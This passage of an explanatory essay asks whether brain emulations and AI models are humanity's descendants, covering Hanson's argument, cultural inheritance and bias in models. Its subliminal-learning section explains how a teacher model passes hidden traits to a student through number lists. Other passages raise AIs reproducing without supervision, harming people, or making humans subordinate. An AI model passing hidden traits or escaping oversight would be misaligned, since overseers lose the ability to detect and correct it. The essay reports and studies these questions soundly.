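| Maria-1 | None | All, to age 60 | No | Yes |
| Maria-2 | None | All, to age 60 | No | Yes |
| Maria-3 | None | All, to age 60, plus ten years of Maria-2's | No | Yes |

Family terms do not fit the emulations well. If copying is like giving birth, Maria-1 and Maria-2 are Nora's sisters, although both remember giving birth to her. If it is more like cloning, they are Maria's late-born twins and Nora's aunts. Or perhaps Maria survived the scan as an emulation, and that emulation is Nora's mother. But Maria-1 and Maria-2 have equal claims to be Maria, and they can't both be her because they are separate individuals.

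We can often decide whether the emulations belong to humanity's line without settling whether either of them is Maria, which is a question about personal identity. If copying is a form of descent, the emulations continue the line even if Maria is dead and they are new people. All three ways of drawing the tree then lead back through Maria or her parents to the rest of humanity.

If Maria-1 is Maria, then she was born to human parents, and even a strict descent criterion has to include her. Someone who excludes Maria-1 for lack of human descent must therefore deny both that she is Maria and that copying made her Maria's descendant.

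### Is copying a kind of descent?

Biologists recognise descent without sex. A strawberry plant can spread by seed or by runners, which take root and become new plants with the same genes. Both kinds of new plant are its descendants. Maria-1 and Maria-2 are like the plants from runners, except that a runner grows from the parent's own cells, whereas only information passes from Maria's brain to the computer.

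The evolutionary argument that species are lineages seems to allow for this kind of copying, because Hanson's clans could also evolve by selection. Copies would diverge as they learned, employers would copy the most useful ones again, and some rare habits would become common. Maria's genes would also influence her copies. If she had inherited an even temper from her father, that would partly explain why Maria-3 was patient.

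A defender of biological descent can answer that reproduction passes on the information needed to grow a new organism, which a record of Maria's brain does not contain. On this view, a girl built from a genome file might descend from humans while Maria-1 does not, because only the girl received what parents normally give their children. This distinction is reasonable, but the defender then has to explain why inheriting half of Maria's DNA establishes descent when inheriting everything she learned does not, even though her friends would recognise her much more by her memories and habits.

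Supporters of copying also need to say which copies count as descendants. A photograph of Maria copies her in one respect, as does a chatbot trained on her diary, but neither is her descendant. Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction helps separate an emulation, which reproduces the causes of her behaviour, from the chatbot, which reproduces only its results. But a computer could also reproduce the workings of Maria's kidney in perfect detail, and nobody would call the simulated kidney her descendant. If the brain is different, it must be because it supports thought, memory and feeling. Copying then counts as descent only when it preserves the right features, so the criterion again depends largely on resemblance.

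### The importance of a body

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli argues that which theory of what we are we accept affects what counts as our extinction. Sauchelli compares animalism, the theory that each of us is a human organism, with the psychological approach, on which each of us is a mind. An animalist can stretch the theory to include later species descended from *Homo sapiens*, but not a system with no biological parts. On some versions of the psychological approach, such a system could be one of us.

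Sauchelli tests the stretched version of animalism with a case in which the environment suddenly deteriorates. People survive by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial material, keeping only the upper parts of their brains or their nervous systems. They might later return to biological bodies. The animalist has to say that we became extinct when the replacement succeeded. Sauchelli suspects many people worried about extinction would not accept this.

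His case keeps some living brain tissue, so it only indirectly supports the view that emulations continue humanity. Suppose instead that people survive the disaster as emulations. A thousand years later, they grow human bodies from stored DNA and arrange the brains to match their own. The resulting people speak our languages and remember their parents. If copying is not descent, humanity ended a thousand years earlier and these people do not continue it. Many of us would more naturally say that humanity had continued as emulations during that time.

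A better reason to care about bodies is that much of human life consists of eating, touching, growing up and growing old, and a brain depends on its body in ways that scientists are still discovering. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes evidence that local circuits control much of what a fly does. An emulation could include a detailed simulated body, which would answer the worry that a brain cannot work properly without one. But a being that can save a backup before a dangerous journey, or run a thousand times faster than its neighbour, would not live a human life merely because it had a simulated body and could feel hunger.

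Someone could reasonably exclude emulations on these grounds, or because of the kinship with human bodies that Finneron-Burns describes. Sauchelli objects that such a feeling needs more justification before it should guide policy. Either way, the appeal to a bodily life concerns what successors are like, so it would also count against the heavily edited people if they became able to live as emulations do, despite their descent from us.

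### Could an emulation be conscious?

An emulation might also reproduce everything Maria does without feeling anything. Sauchelli is not convinced that a digital system can have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, see no obstacle in principle to digital consciousness.

Asking the emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question. Maria used to say that she was conscious, and an accurate emulation reproduces whatever processes in her brain made her say it, so Maria-1 will say the same whether or not she feels anything. Evidence would have to come from a better theory of how brains produce consciousness. Scientists might be able to test such a theory by replacing small parts of a living person's brain and asking what had changed, but a replacement part that worked perfectly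 would leave the person's answers the same.

If emulations feel nothing, copying could still be a form of descent, just as birth would still be one if our distant descendants lost all feeling. But a world containing only such emulations would have lost nearly everything that made humanity's survival worth wanting. This is a strong reason not to scan the whole population while we don't know whether emulations feel anything. If Maria-1 turns out to feel nothing, Nora and Omar are still alive, whereas scanning everyone, if it killed them, would leave nobody to discover the mistake.

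## The argument that AI systems are our cultural descendants

Some writers argue that AI language models are humanity's descendants because people inherit culture as well as genes, and AI systems can inherit the culture without the genes. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people rather than copying one person's brain, as an emulation would.

### Two channels of inheritance

According to dual inheritance theory, humans evolve through two interacting channels, genes and culture. Culture here means information that people get from one another through teaching, learning and imitation. Feldman and Laland (1996) date the start of the mathematical work to 1973, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a simple model of how culture passes between people. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the theory in the 1980s, and Joseph Henrich later refined its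 account of whom people copy.

A girl gets her genes from two biological parents, but she can learn from anyone. Her mother may teach her to bake bread (vertical transmission), a teacher may pass on a love of chemistry (oblique transmission), and a friend may pass on a slang word (horizontal transmission). McElreath and Henrich point out that a person can have many cultural parents, some of whom may contribute much more than others. One teacher can influence a thousand pupils, so a new habit can spread through a population much faster than it could through parents alone.

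People are biased in what they copy from others, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) sorts these biases into three types. With a content bias, people judge the thing itself, as when a farmer adopts a plough because it works better. With a context bias, they copy someone who is successful or admired. This saves them from working out which habits led to the success, but they may pick up useless or harmful habits too. With a frequency-dependent bias, they pay attention to how common a habit is, and often do what most people around them do. Henrich and Boyd (2002) note that many models of cultural evolution allow for substantial copying error.

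Milk drinking shows how the two channels interact. Until about 7,500 years ago, people stopped producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, soon after weaning. Then some communities took up herding, and adults who could still digest milk had an extra source of food. People learned herding from one another, while the genetic variant that keeps lactase production going passed from parent to child. One estimate for a Scandinavian population is that carriers had roughly 9 to 19 percent more surviving children than non-carriers. At 10 percent, the share of carriers would rise from 1 percent to half the population in about 50 generations, or 1,500 years. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman applied their theory to this case in *On the theory of evolution under genetic and cultural transmission* (1989). Feldman and Laland give another example, from West Africa, where yam farmers cut down trees and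 rainwater then collects in pools where mosquitoes breed. The mosquitoes spread malaria, so the sickle cell variant, which protects against it, becomes more common.

### A habit that spreads while births fall

Herding helped people have more children, but culture can also work against reproduction. Suppose some people in a population come to prefer small families, and adults with this preference have 80 percent as many children as other adults. For simplicity, each child has one parent. Half of all children copy their parent's preference, and the rest copy another adult of the parent's generation. Adults with small families have more time for prestigious careers, so a child who copies a non-parent is 1.5 times as likely to pick any given adult with the preference as any given adult without it. This setup adds prestige to a rule in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution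 of cooperation*, under which a child copies its parent with probability v and a random elder otherwise.

If a fraction p of adults have the preference, the fraction in the next generation is

p′ = v × wp / (wp + 1 − p) + (1 − v) × bp / (bp + 1 − p),

where v is the share of children who copy their parent (0.5), w is the relative number of children (0.8) and b is the relative influence (1.5). The first term covers children who copy their parent, and the second covers the rest. While the preference is rare, its share grows each generation by a factor of about vw + (1 − v)b, which is 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15. It therefore spreads by about 15 percent per generation even though the people who have it have 20 percent fewer children.

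| Generation | Share of adults who prefer small families |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 50 | 73% |

If every child copied its parent, the factor would be 0.8 and the preference would die out. If nine in ten children did, the preference would spread only if adults with small families were more than 2.8 times as influential as others.

Real birth rates have fallen much faster than this, within about 200 years. Adults also copy their peers, which speeds up the decline, but many researchers put more weight on the rising cost of raising and educating children. Colleran notes that the economic and cultural explanations often make the same predictions, so they are hard to tell apart. Groups that limit outside influence offer some evidence for the cultural explanation. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post by Robin Hanson, quotes Richerson and Boyd on the Amish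 and the Hutterites, who have kept large families despite considerable wealth.

It's unclear whether culture can keep fertility low for long. Colleran describes a model by Martin Kolk and his colleagues in which people who inherit a preference for large families eventually dominate the population unless new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing. In *The interplay of genetic and cultural evolution*, Collins reports a similar argument by El Mouden and colleagues that genetic selection tends to realign cultural success with reproductive success.

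These limits exist because culture has so far needed people to carry it. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, grew to several thousand members in nineteenth-century America by winning converts and taking in orphans. They depended on other people's children, and have now almost died out. If machines could carry a culture, it could survive even if no one had children.

### Moravec's mind children

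In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent robots to take over the whole of human culture, including the work of building and improving robots, "without the genes that built us". He called this a genetic takeover and the robots our "artificial progeny". The idea attracted him partly because biological children inherit our genes but little of what we have learned, so much of a person's mental life dies with them.

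Hanson turned the idea into an argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). It has five steps.

1. Natural selection acts on whatever gets copied, whether or not it is made of DNA.
2. Most human inheritance is now cultural. Hanson redefines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. He says that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture.
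3. AI systems inherit our culture. Developers are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music and law, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build.
4. AI systems are therefore literally our descendants.
5. Selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, so hostility to future AIs is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

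Hanson thinks evolution has made us wary of rivals who live alongside us and indulgent towards our descendants. On his account, people who fear AI are treating descendants as if they were rivals.

### Selection without DNA

The argument's first and least controversial step is that natural selection doesn't require DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three standard conditions for it: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet these conditions, but argue that a process can meet them and still be only marginally Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, lines of descent branch without rejoining, and change comes in small steps that nobody planned. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from their competitors, replace whole designs at once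 and choose many features in advance. Boudry and Friederich compare this to breeding domestic animals, though they warn that AIs might one day "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

The more tangled a line of descent is, the less it resembles a family tree. Hanson could reply that human culture is just as tangled and that we inherit it. That's true, but we don't usually call the people who pass it on our ancestors. A physicist who learns relativity inherits it from Einstein without being descended from him.

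### Is most human inheritance cultural?

The second step conflates the claim that culture explains most of how human life has changed with the claim that most of what we inherit is cultural. A baby born ten thousand years ago would probably learn to read, drive and use a phone as easily as anyone else if she grew up in a modern city. This suggests that most of the change since then is cultural, but it doesn't follow that most of our inheritance is. A newborn feels hunger and pain without being taught, and these capacities don't show up as change because every generation inherits them.

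We also cannot easily say how much of an inheritance is genetic and how much is cultural when genes and culture work together. A Danish woman drinks milk because her ancestors kept cattle and because she has the genetic variant that lets her digest it. She would have no milk without the cattle, and the milk might make her ill without the variant, so it makes little sense to attribute most of the result to either one.

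AI systems would inherit through only one of these channels. Human culture developed among creatures who got hungry, grew old and loved their children. A system could learn every lullaby and still not find a baby's crying hard to bear. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers that AIs will inherit our behaviours even without the DNA that encodes them in us, and he calls DNA a "temporary choice" of encoding that was never going to last forever. If behaviour is what counts, the third step depends on how much human behaviour AI systems acquire, which researchers can measure.

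It also matters whose culture AI systems acquire. Many languages have little or no written form, and the people who speak them leave few traces in the text that developers use to train AI. Whole communities could therefore pass on nothing to AI systems, just as some individual ancestors pass on no DNA to a descendant.

### Pebbles and novels

Hanson insists that he uses "descendant" literally, and he accepts some odd consequences. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically the person's descendants. They aren't valuable descendants, because they share few of the person's features and friction soon stops them. An avalanche lasts a little longer, and a computer virus that can alter its own copies might last longer still. A novel is also its author's descendant, and so are other writers who imitate it and the novels they write.

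A commenter on Hanson's post objected that very few evolutionary biologists would accept this use of the word. Hanson might reply that scientists often broaden the meanings of everyday words, and that the general theory of selection needs a term for things that inherit without DNA.

But Hanson's argument needs a distinction between descendants and rivals, and his wide definition undermines it. He counts anyone we influence to behave more like us as a cultural descendant. A grandmother who picks up a slang word from her grandson becomes his descendant in this sense. A company that copies a competitor's product becomes the competitor's descendant and also a more dangerous rival. So even if AIs are our descendants, they may also be our rivals.

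Hanson's best answer is that some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. They deserve more if they inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many circumstances. Kicked pebbles do badly on most of these criteria, while Hanson expects advanced AIs to do well.

A human child usually does well on all four of Hanson's criteria. Advanced AIs might well spread widely, but they would need our support only until they could manage without us. How many of our features they inherit depends on whether we count bodies and feelings. People who fear AI worry that it would harm our other descendants. If an AI killed our grandchildren, it would fail the third criterion no matter how much of our culture it had inherited.

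Calling AIs our descendants therefore doesn't show that they will be safe. Hanson needs a separate argument for that, and he offered one in 2023. He argued that AI was improving gradually and that developers tested and monitored their systems closely, so AIs were unlikely to suddenly start killing people. The strength of this argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are our descendants.

### Which line of descent?

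Tyler (2024), in *Are AIs really our descendants?*, objects that Hanson muddles different kinds of inheritance. A human carries several lines that reproduce separately, including human DNA, gut bacteria, and memes, which are pieces of culture that spread by copying. Each line has its own parents and generations, so "descendant" means little until we say which line we mean. AIs may descend from our memes but not from our DNA. Tyler adds that Hanson's classification would count even the gut bacteria we excrete as our descendants.

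If AIs replaced humans, the genetic line would end but part of the cultural line would continue. Tyler concludes that hostility to AI is "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage", not an evolutionary mistake. Moravec had described the takeover in similar terms, as a race that our DNA would lose.

After 50 generations in the small-family model, the preference for small families has spread widely, but the people who held it have left fewer genetic descendants than their neighbours. Their success depends on whether we count their cultural or genetic line, and we can't use the theory of natural selection to decide which one we ought to care about. Hanson's fifth step fails as he states it, because indulging AIs might be good for a cultural line but disastrous for a genetic one.

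Many people already put culture before biological descent. We don't usually think a chemist has made a mistake if she has no children because she gives her life to research. She might reasonably care more about whether anyone is still doing chemistry in ten thousand years than about whether anyone carries her DNA. This is a good reason to allow people to side with their cultural descendants, but it doesn't show that people who want human children to inherit the Earth are mistaken.

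Culture also has many lines of descent. AIs might have learned a great deal of English and physics but almost nothing of the dialect or way of life of a Hutterite farmer's community. If such AIs replaced humanity, the farmer would lose her cultural line as well as her genetic one, even though other people's culture survived.

Hanson's own analogy has the same problem. He imagines someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space might eventually outnumber or even kill those who stay behind. He thinks this is a mistake, because the people in space would be our descendants too. But he accepts that someone might reasonably object if they expected their own descendants to be poorly suited to space. Nobody's biological children can grow up to be AIs, so for AI this exception covers everyone who cares about their genetic line.

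Hanson also accepts that once people live both on Earth and in space, each group might sensibly favour its own members. By the same reasoning, humans could sensibly favour humans as soon as human-level AIs exist, so his argument is at most an objection to hostility towards AIs that don't exist yet.

### A reason to care?

Another objection is that even if AIs are our descendants in Hanson's sense, this gives us no reason to care about them. The reader who objected to Hanson's definition argued that stretching the word "descendant" to cover AIs doesn't extend our feelings for human descendants to them. Similarly, a company is legally a person for some purposes, but we don't conclude that we should mourn when one goes bankrupt. Another reader thought that people rarely care about descendants as such. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what humans have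 in common.

Descendants can also be deadly. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers that have become separate evolutionary lines, including one that causes facial tumours in Tasmanian devils. It began in the cells of a single devil and now spreads when devils bite each other. Every tumour cell descends from that first devil and carries DNA copied from it. The tumour therefore has a stronger claim to be a devil's literal descendant than an AI has to be ours, yet the surviving devils would be far better off without it.

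Hanson could exclude the tumour because it harms the devils' other descendants, but then the harm matters more than the descent. He might add that selection favours creatures that support their descendants, but we don't normally treat reproductive success as a duty. If it were one, every healthy man ought to donate sperm to as many clinics as would take it. Whether we should discount an attachment because evolution produced it is a separate question.

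A better reply is that people often want descendants so they can pass on what they love. A composer without children may care a great deal about the pupils who will play her music after she dies. Hanson expects AIs to inherit music, friendship and a love of inquiry. If AIs really enjoyed these things, we would naturally care about those AIs.

The history would matter somewhat. The composer would feel differently about strangers on another planet who happened to write the same tunes, because they wouldn't be playing *her* music. Cultural descent might therefore give us some further reason to care about AIs. But a player piano can carry on her music too, and she wouldn't think of it as a successor. She wants someone to understand and enjoy the music, so the argument still depends on what AIs are like.

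### Could AI become part of the human line?

AI and humanity could also merge, although the argument so far has been about two separate lines, one of which might replace the other. In what biologists call a transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. Single cells became animals and plants in this way. Much earlier, one microbe began living inside another, and its descendants became mitochondria.

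Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, proposes that such a transition can also begin with something the lineage itself has produced. He calls this an autogenic transition and considers three ways it might happen with humans and AI, though he says the analysis is speculative.

In the first, AI systems last for a long time and change the conditions in which people live and reproduce, but do not reproduce themselves. Rainey thinks that present-day language models broadly fit this description, because developers retrain and update them, so they improve without having offspring. He places them closer to tools and language than to children, and says such systems have "persistence without descent". Hanson would disagree, because he counts the later version of a thing as a descendant of the earlier one, but they would mostly be disagreeing about what "descendant" means.

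In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, and then form partnerships with humans. If each partner did better when the other did, selection might favour cooperation, as it sometimes does between species. But their interests could also diverge, and the partnership would then need a way to stop one side from exploiting the other.

In the third, AI becomes part of what children inherit from their parents. Suppose every newborn receives an AI system built from the ones her parents used. It contains the family's stories, helps her learn to speak and changes as she grows up. If she has children, each receives a new system built from hers and her partner's. If she has none, her system is not passed on. People and their AI systems would then reproduce together, and selection could act on the pair. A reliable social rule would be enough for this, without adding anything to human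 DNA.

Today, a company can copy one AI model to millions of people, and the model's success doesn't depend on whether any of them have children. Tyler makes a similar point about memes. When people learned mostly from their families, a meme that stopped its hosts from having children would have had fewer people to spread to, but a meme that spreads among strangers can do well even if its hosts are childless. A woman's mitochondria die out in her line unless she has a daughter. An AI that passed only from parents to children would similarly depend on human families, which would make it less likely to become humanity's rival.

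People in Rainey's third scenario would clearly meet the descent criterion, since each would have human parents. They would inherit the AI just as we inherit mitochondria, whose distant ancestors were free-living bacteria. AI could then join the human line without replacing it.

Even if humans joined the line of descent, they might not stay in charge of it. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could likewise remain essential but become subordinate to AI, and that having created the AI "would confer no protection".

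He thinks businesses might be an early route to this. Suppose a company stores all its routines and training methods in an AI system, then copies the system to a new branch, where it recruits and trains the staff. The branches that copy themselves most reliably spread fastest, and they keep the employees who best follow the system's instructions. Those employees could go on having children for thousands of years, so humanity would continue by descent even if the AI made nearly every important decision.

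## What AI models inherit from people and from one another

Hanson's argument depends on AI systems inheriting a large part of human culture. Researchers can check this by comparing what models write with what people write, say and believe. They have found that models inherit much more from some people than from others, and that models can also pass traits to one another.

### How training copies culture

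Developers first train a language model to predict text. Software splits an enormous collection of writing into words and parts of words, and the model estimates how likely each one is to come next. Suppose a story in the collection says that a guest arrived and Ruth put the kettle on to make some tea. Given the text before "tea", the model might assign a 40 percent chance to "coffee" and a 30 percent chance to "tea". The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make "tea" more likely there. Over a vast number of these corrections, the model learns grammar, facts and customs, such as offering a guest a drink. The weights mostly store patterns rather than whole texts, although models can reproduce some passages that appear often in the collection.

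At this stage the model can continue a bully's speech as readily as a nurse's, so developers adjust it further. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a method in which hired workers judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers use those predictions to train the first. Some developers also write principles, such as honesty, and have a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit them. They then use the rewritten answers for training.

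A model has millions of cultural parents, but some influence it far more than others. One novelist's books may barely affect it, while the few people who write its principles can affect how it answers everyone.

Much of what children learn never reaches AI models. A child learns what "hot" means by touching a radiator, and she learns manners from the people who feed her. She wants their approval long before she understands their reasons, and she may keep a family custom for life because it reminds her of them. A model can learn the custom and the reasons for it without having depended on anyone.

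Missing an experience doesn't always prevent someone from inheriting the culture built on it. People blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from conversation, and they are full members of their culture. But they also get hungry, fall ill and lose their parents, and a model does none of these things. Cameras and robot bodies might supply some of the missing experience, though they wouldn't give a model a childhood.

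### Whose culture do models reflect?

In their 2023 paper *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues objected that researchers were calling language models "human-like" without saying which humans they meant. They found that a model's answers to psychological tests were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Its answers were less similar to those of people in societies that differed more from these.

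Newer models still lean towards individualism. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models, covering ten countries and seven languages. The researchers scored 840 answers by how far they favoured the individual over the group, and compared them with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. On the study's scale, the models were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey respondents. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, and was widest for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles.

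Japan was the only country for which the models' answers were less individualist than the survey responses, by 0.43 points. The study attributes this to the models repeating a traditional stereotype of Japan. If so, a model can inherit what has been written about a people instead of what they now think.

The comparison is imperfect because advice to one person differs from a survey answer. A Nigerian counsellor might also give more individualist advice than the average Nigerian's survey answers would suggest. But *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a similar bias more directly. When asked to answer survey questions as a "typical person", models gave answers that fell among those of Catholic European countries on a map of the world's values. Telling a model which country to represent only partly corrected the bias.

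The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On one survey question about religion, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the average American answer is 6.7 out of 10, but 39 percent of Americans answer 10. A model that always answered 7 would be close to the American average but misrepresent a large part of the country.

These studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether the bias came from the original text, the raters or the written principles. A perfectly faithful copy of every culture may not be desirable. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) argues that developers need to balance reflecting the world's diversity against protecting human rights. Developers should probably train models not to defend forced marriage, even though doing so deliberately leaves out part of some people's culture.

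### Stories passed along a chain

Psychologists have long studied cultural inheritance with a version of the game of telephone. One person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett and explains that what remains after many retellings can reveal the learners' own biases. In such experiments, invented languages have become more structured, and made-up systems of colour names have come to resemble those of real languages.

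In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield used stories from earlier experiments on people to test ChatGPT in transmission chains, where each retelling becomes the source for the next. The model tended to keep the same kinds of material as people do, including threats, bad news, social information and details that fit gender stereotypes. This suggests that models inherit both our culture and some of our habits in passing it on.

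Small biases can accumulate when models pass text only to one another. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as models passed them on. These properties tended to drift towards particular levels, called attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it depended on the model, its size, its instructions and the starting text.

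Suppose a model's retellings pull stories toward a cheerfulness score of 60 out of 100, and each retelling closes a tenth of the remaining gap. A gloomy story that starts at 20 rises only to 24 in the first retelling, which a reader might not notice. After 20 retellings it is at about 55, and a cheerful story that started at 80 is at about 62, so the two stories are about 7 points apart instead of 60.

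Developers don't normally train models in a chain like this, and they can keep using the original human texts. So the experiments are better evidence of how models would change a culture left to them than of what has happened so far.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can also pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated text, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a "student" model on the remaining numbers without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before training.

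Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in the smaller Qwen model. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student started training from different random weights. The team gave a mathematical reason why starting from the same weights should matter.

Suppose a teacher and a student model start with the same weights, and extra training on cats moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJd. Multiplying this change by d gives the same multiple of |Jd|², which measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. Since a square can't be negative, the step either moves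 the student towards the teacher or leaves it no closer. This holds even if the prompt is a list of numbers. If the models started from unrelated weights, d would not be small and one J would not describe both models, so the argument would fail.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that a shared start helps but isn't necessary. They used small models that differed in known ways, and compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal for those students only.

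| Teacher and student (Pythia models, except the last row) | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

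In the OLMo models, sharing a collection of training text mattered at least as much as sharing starting weights. A student may acquire its teacher's preference for an animal partly by learning which numbers the teacher uses most often. Tang and colleagues made new lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and these still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

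Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel of inheritance. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, and its chance of naming wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent. But when they removed the opening instruction that had told the student its name during training, the figure was only 12.9 percent. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights of a different model, so both teams may be right about the models they tested. So far, the effect seems real but hard to predict, and much of the evidence comes from small models and tests of favourite animals.

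### Do models have a lineage of their own?

In one sense, AI models already inherit from one another. Developers often make a new model by copying an older one's weights and training the copy further, so it starts with everything the older model had learned. Models can also inherit through subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another's outputs picks up traits that those outputs don't appear to contain. This works best between closely related models, much as interbreeding gets harder as populations grow apart, and in both cases there is no sharp point at which the two become too distant.

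But these lines of descent are as tangled as the ones Boudry and Friederich describe. A developer can train one student model on the outputs of several unrelated teacher models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that preferences can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

Models could have their own lineage and still be our cultural descendants, just as jazz has its own teachers and pupils but descends from older music. In the cat experiments, even the trait came from people, because a researcher had told the teacher model to love cats. But the same process could pass on a quirk that nobody chose, and people reading the training data might never find it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that this matters more as text written by models becomes central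 to training leading systems.

### People who talk like ChatGPT

People may also have begun to copy models. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", far more than people did. Geng, Chen and colleagues found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) that words typical of language models had become more common in the abstracts of machine-learning papers and in conference talks. But scientists can paste ChatGPT's sentences into a paper, or read them aloud in a talk, without adopting its vocabulary.

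In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech by transcribing 737,083 hours of podcasts. They estimated how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had previously followed the same trend. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

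An experiment with 496 people supports the conclusion that models caused the change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

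People can also start to avoid words they associate with AI. Once journalists and social media users began to treat "delve" as a sign of AI writing, podcasters used it less, and its use in science and technology podcasts fell to about 15 percent below the expected level. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed popular.

The podcasts were all in English, and the experiment lasted a single session. People can also adopt words without adopting beliefs, and Yakura and colleagues leave open whether people also pick up ways of thinking from chatbots. Still, the results show that culture now passes in both directions between people and AI models, so some podcasters are already descendants of ChatGPT on Hanson's wide definition of "descendant".

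### How much of AI development is done by AI?

Models now also help build their successors. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its model Claude carries out. Its scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

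Anthropic used Claude to produce these figures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, and no standard method lets outsiders compare companies.

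An outside assessment in November partly supports this account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers. But readers can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

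Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it measures work rather than inheritance. Fixing a fault in the software that trains the next model might not make that model any more like Claude. Claude would pass on much more by writing the model's training text or grading its answers, but the figure doesn't separate those tasks from the rest.

### Could the human inheritance fade?

Most of the knowledge in today's models comes from human writing, though they reflect that writing selectively. Whether later models inherit as much from us will depend partly on how much they learn directly from people.

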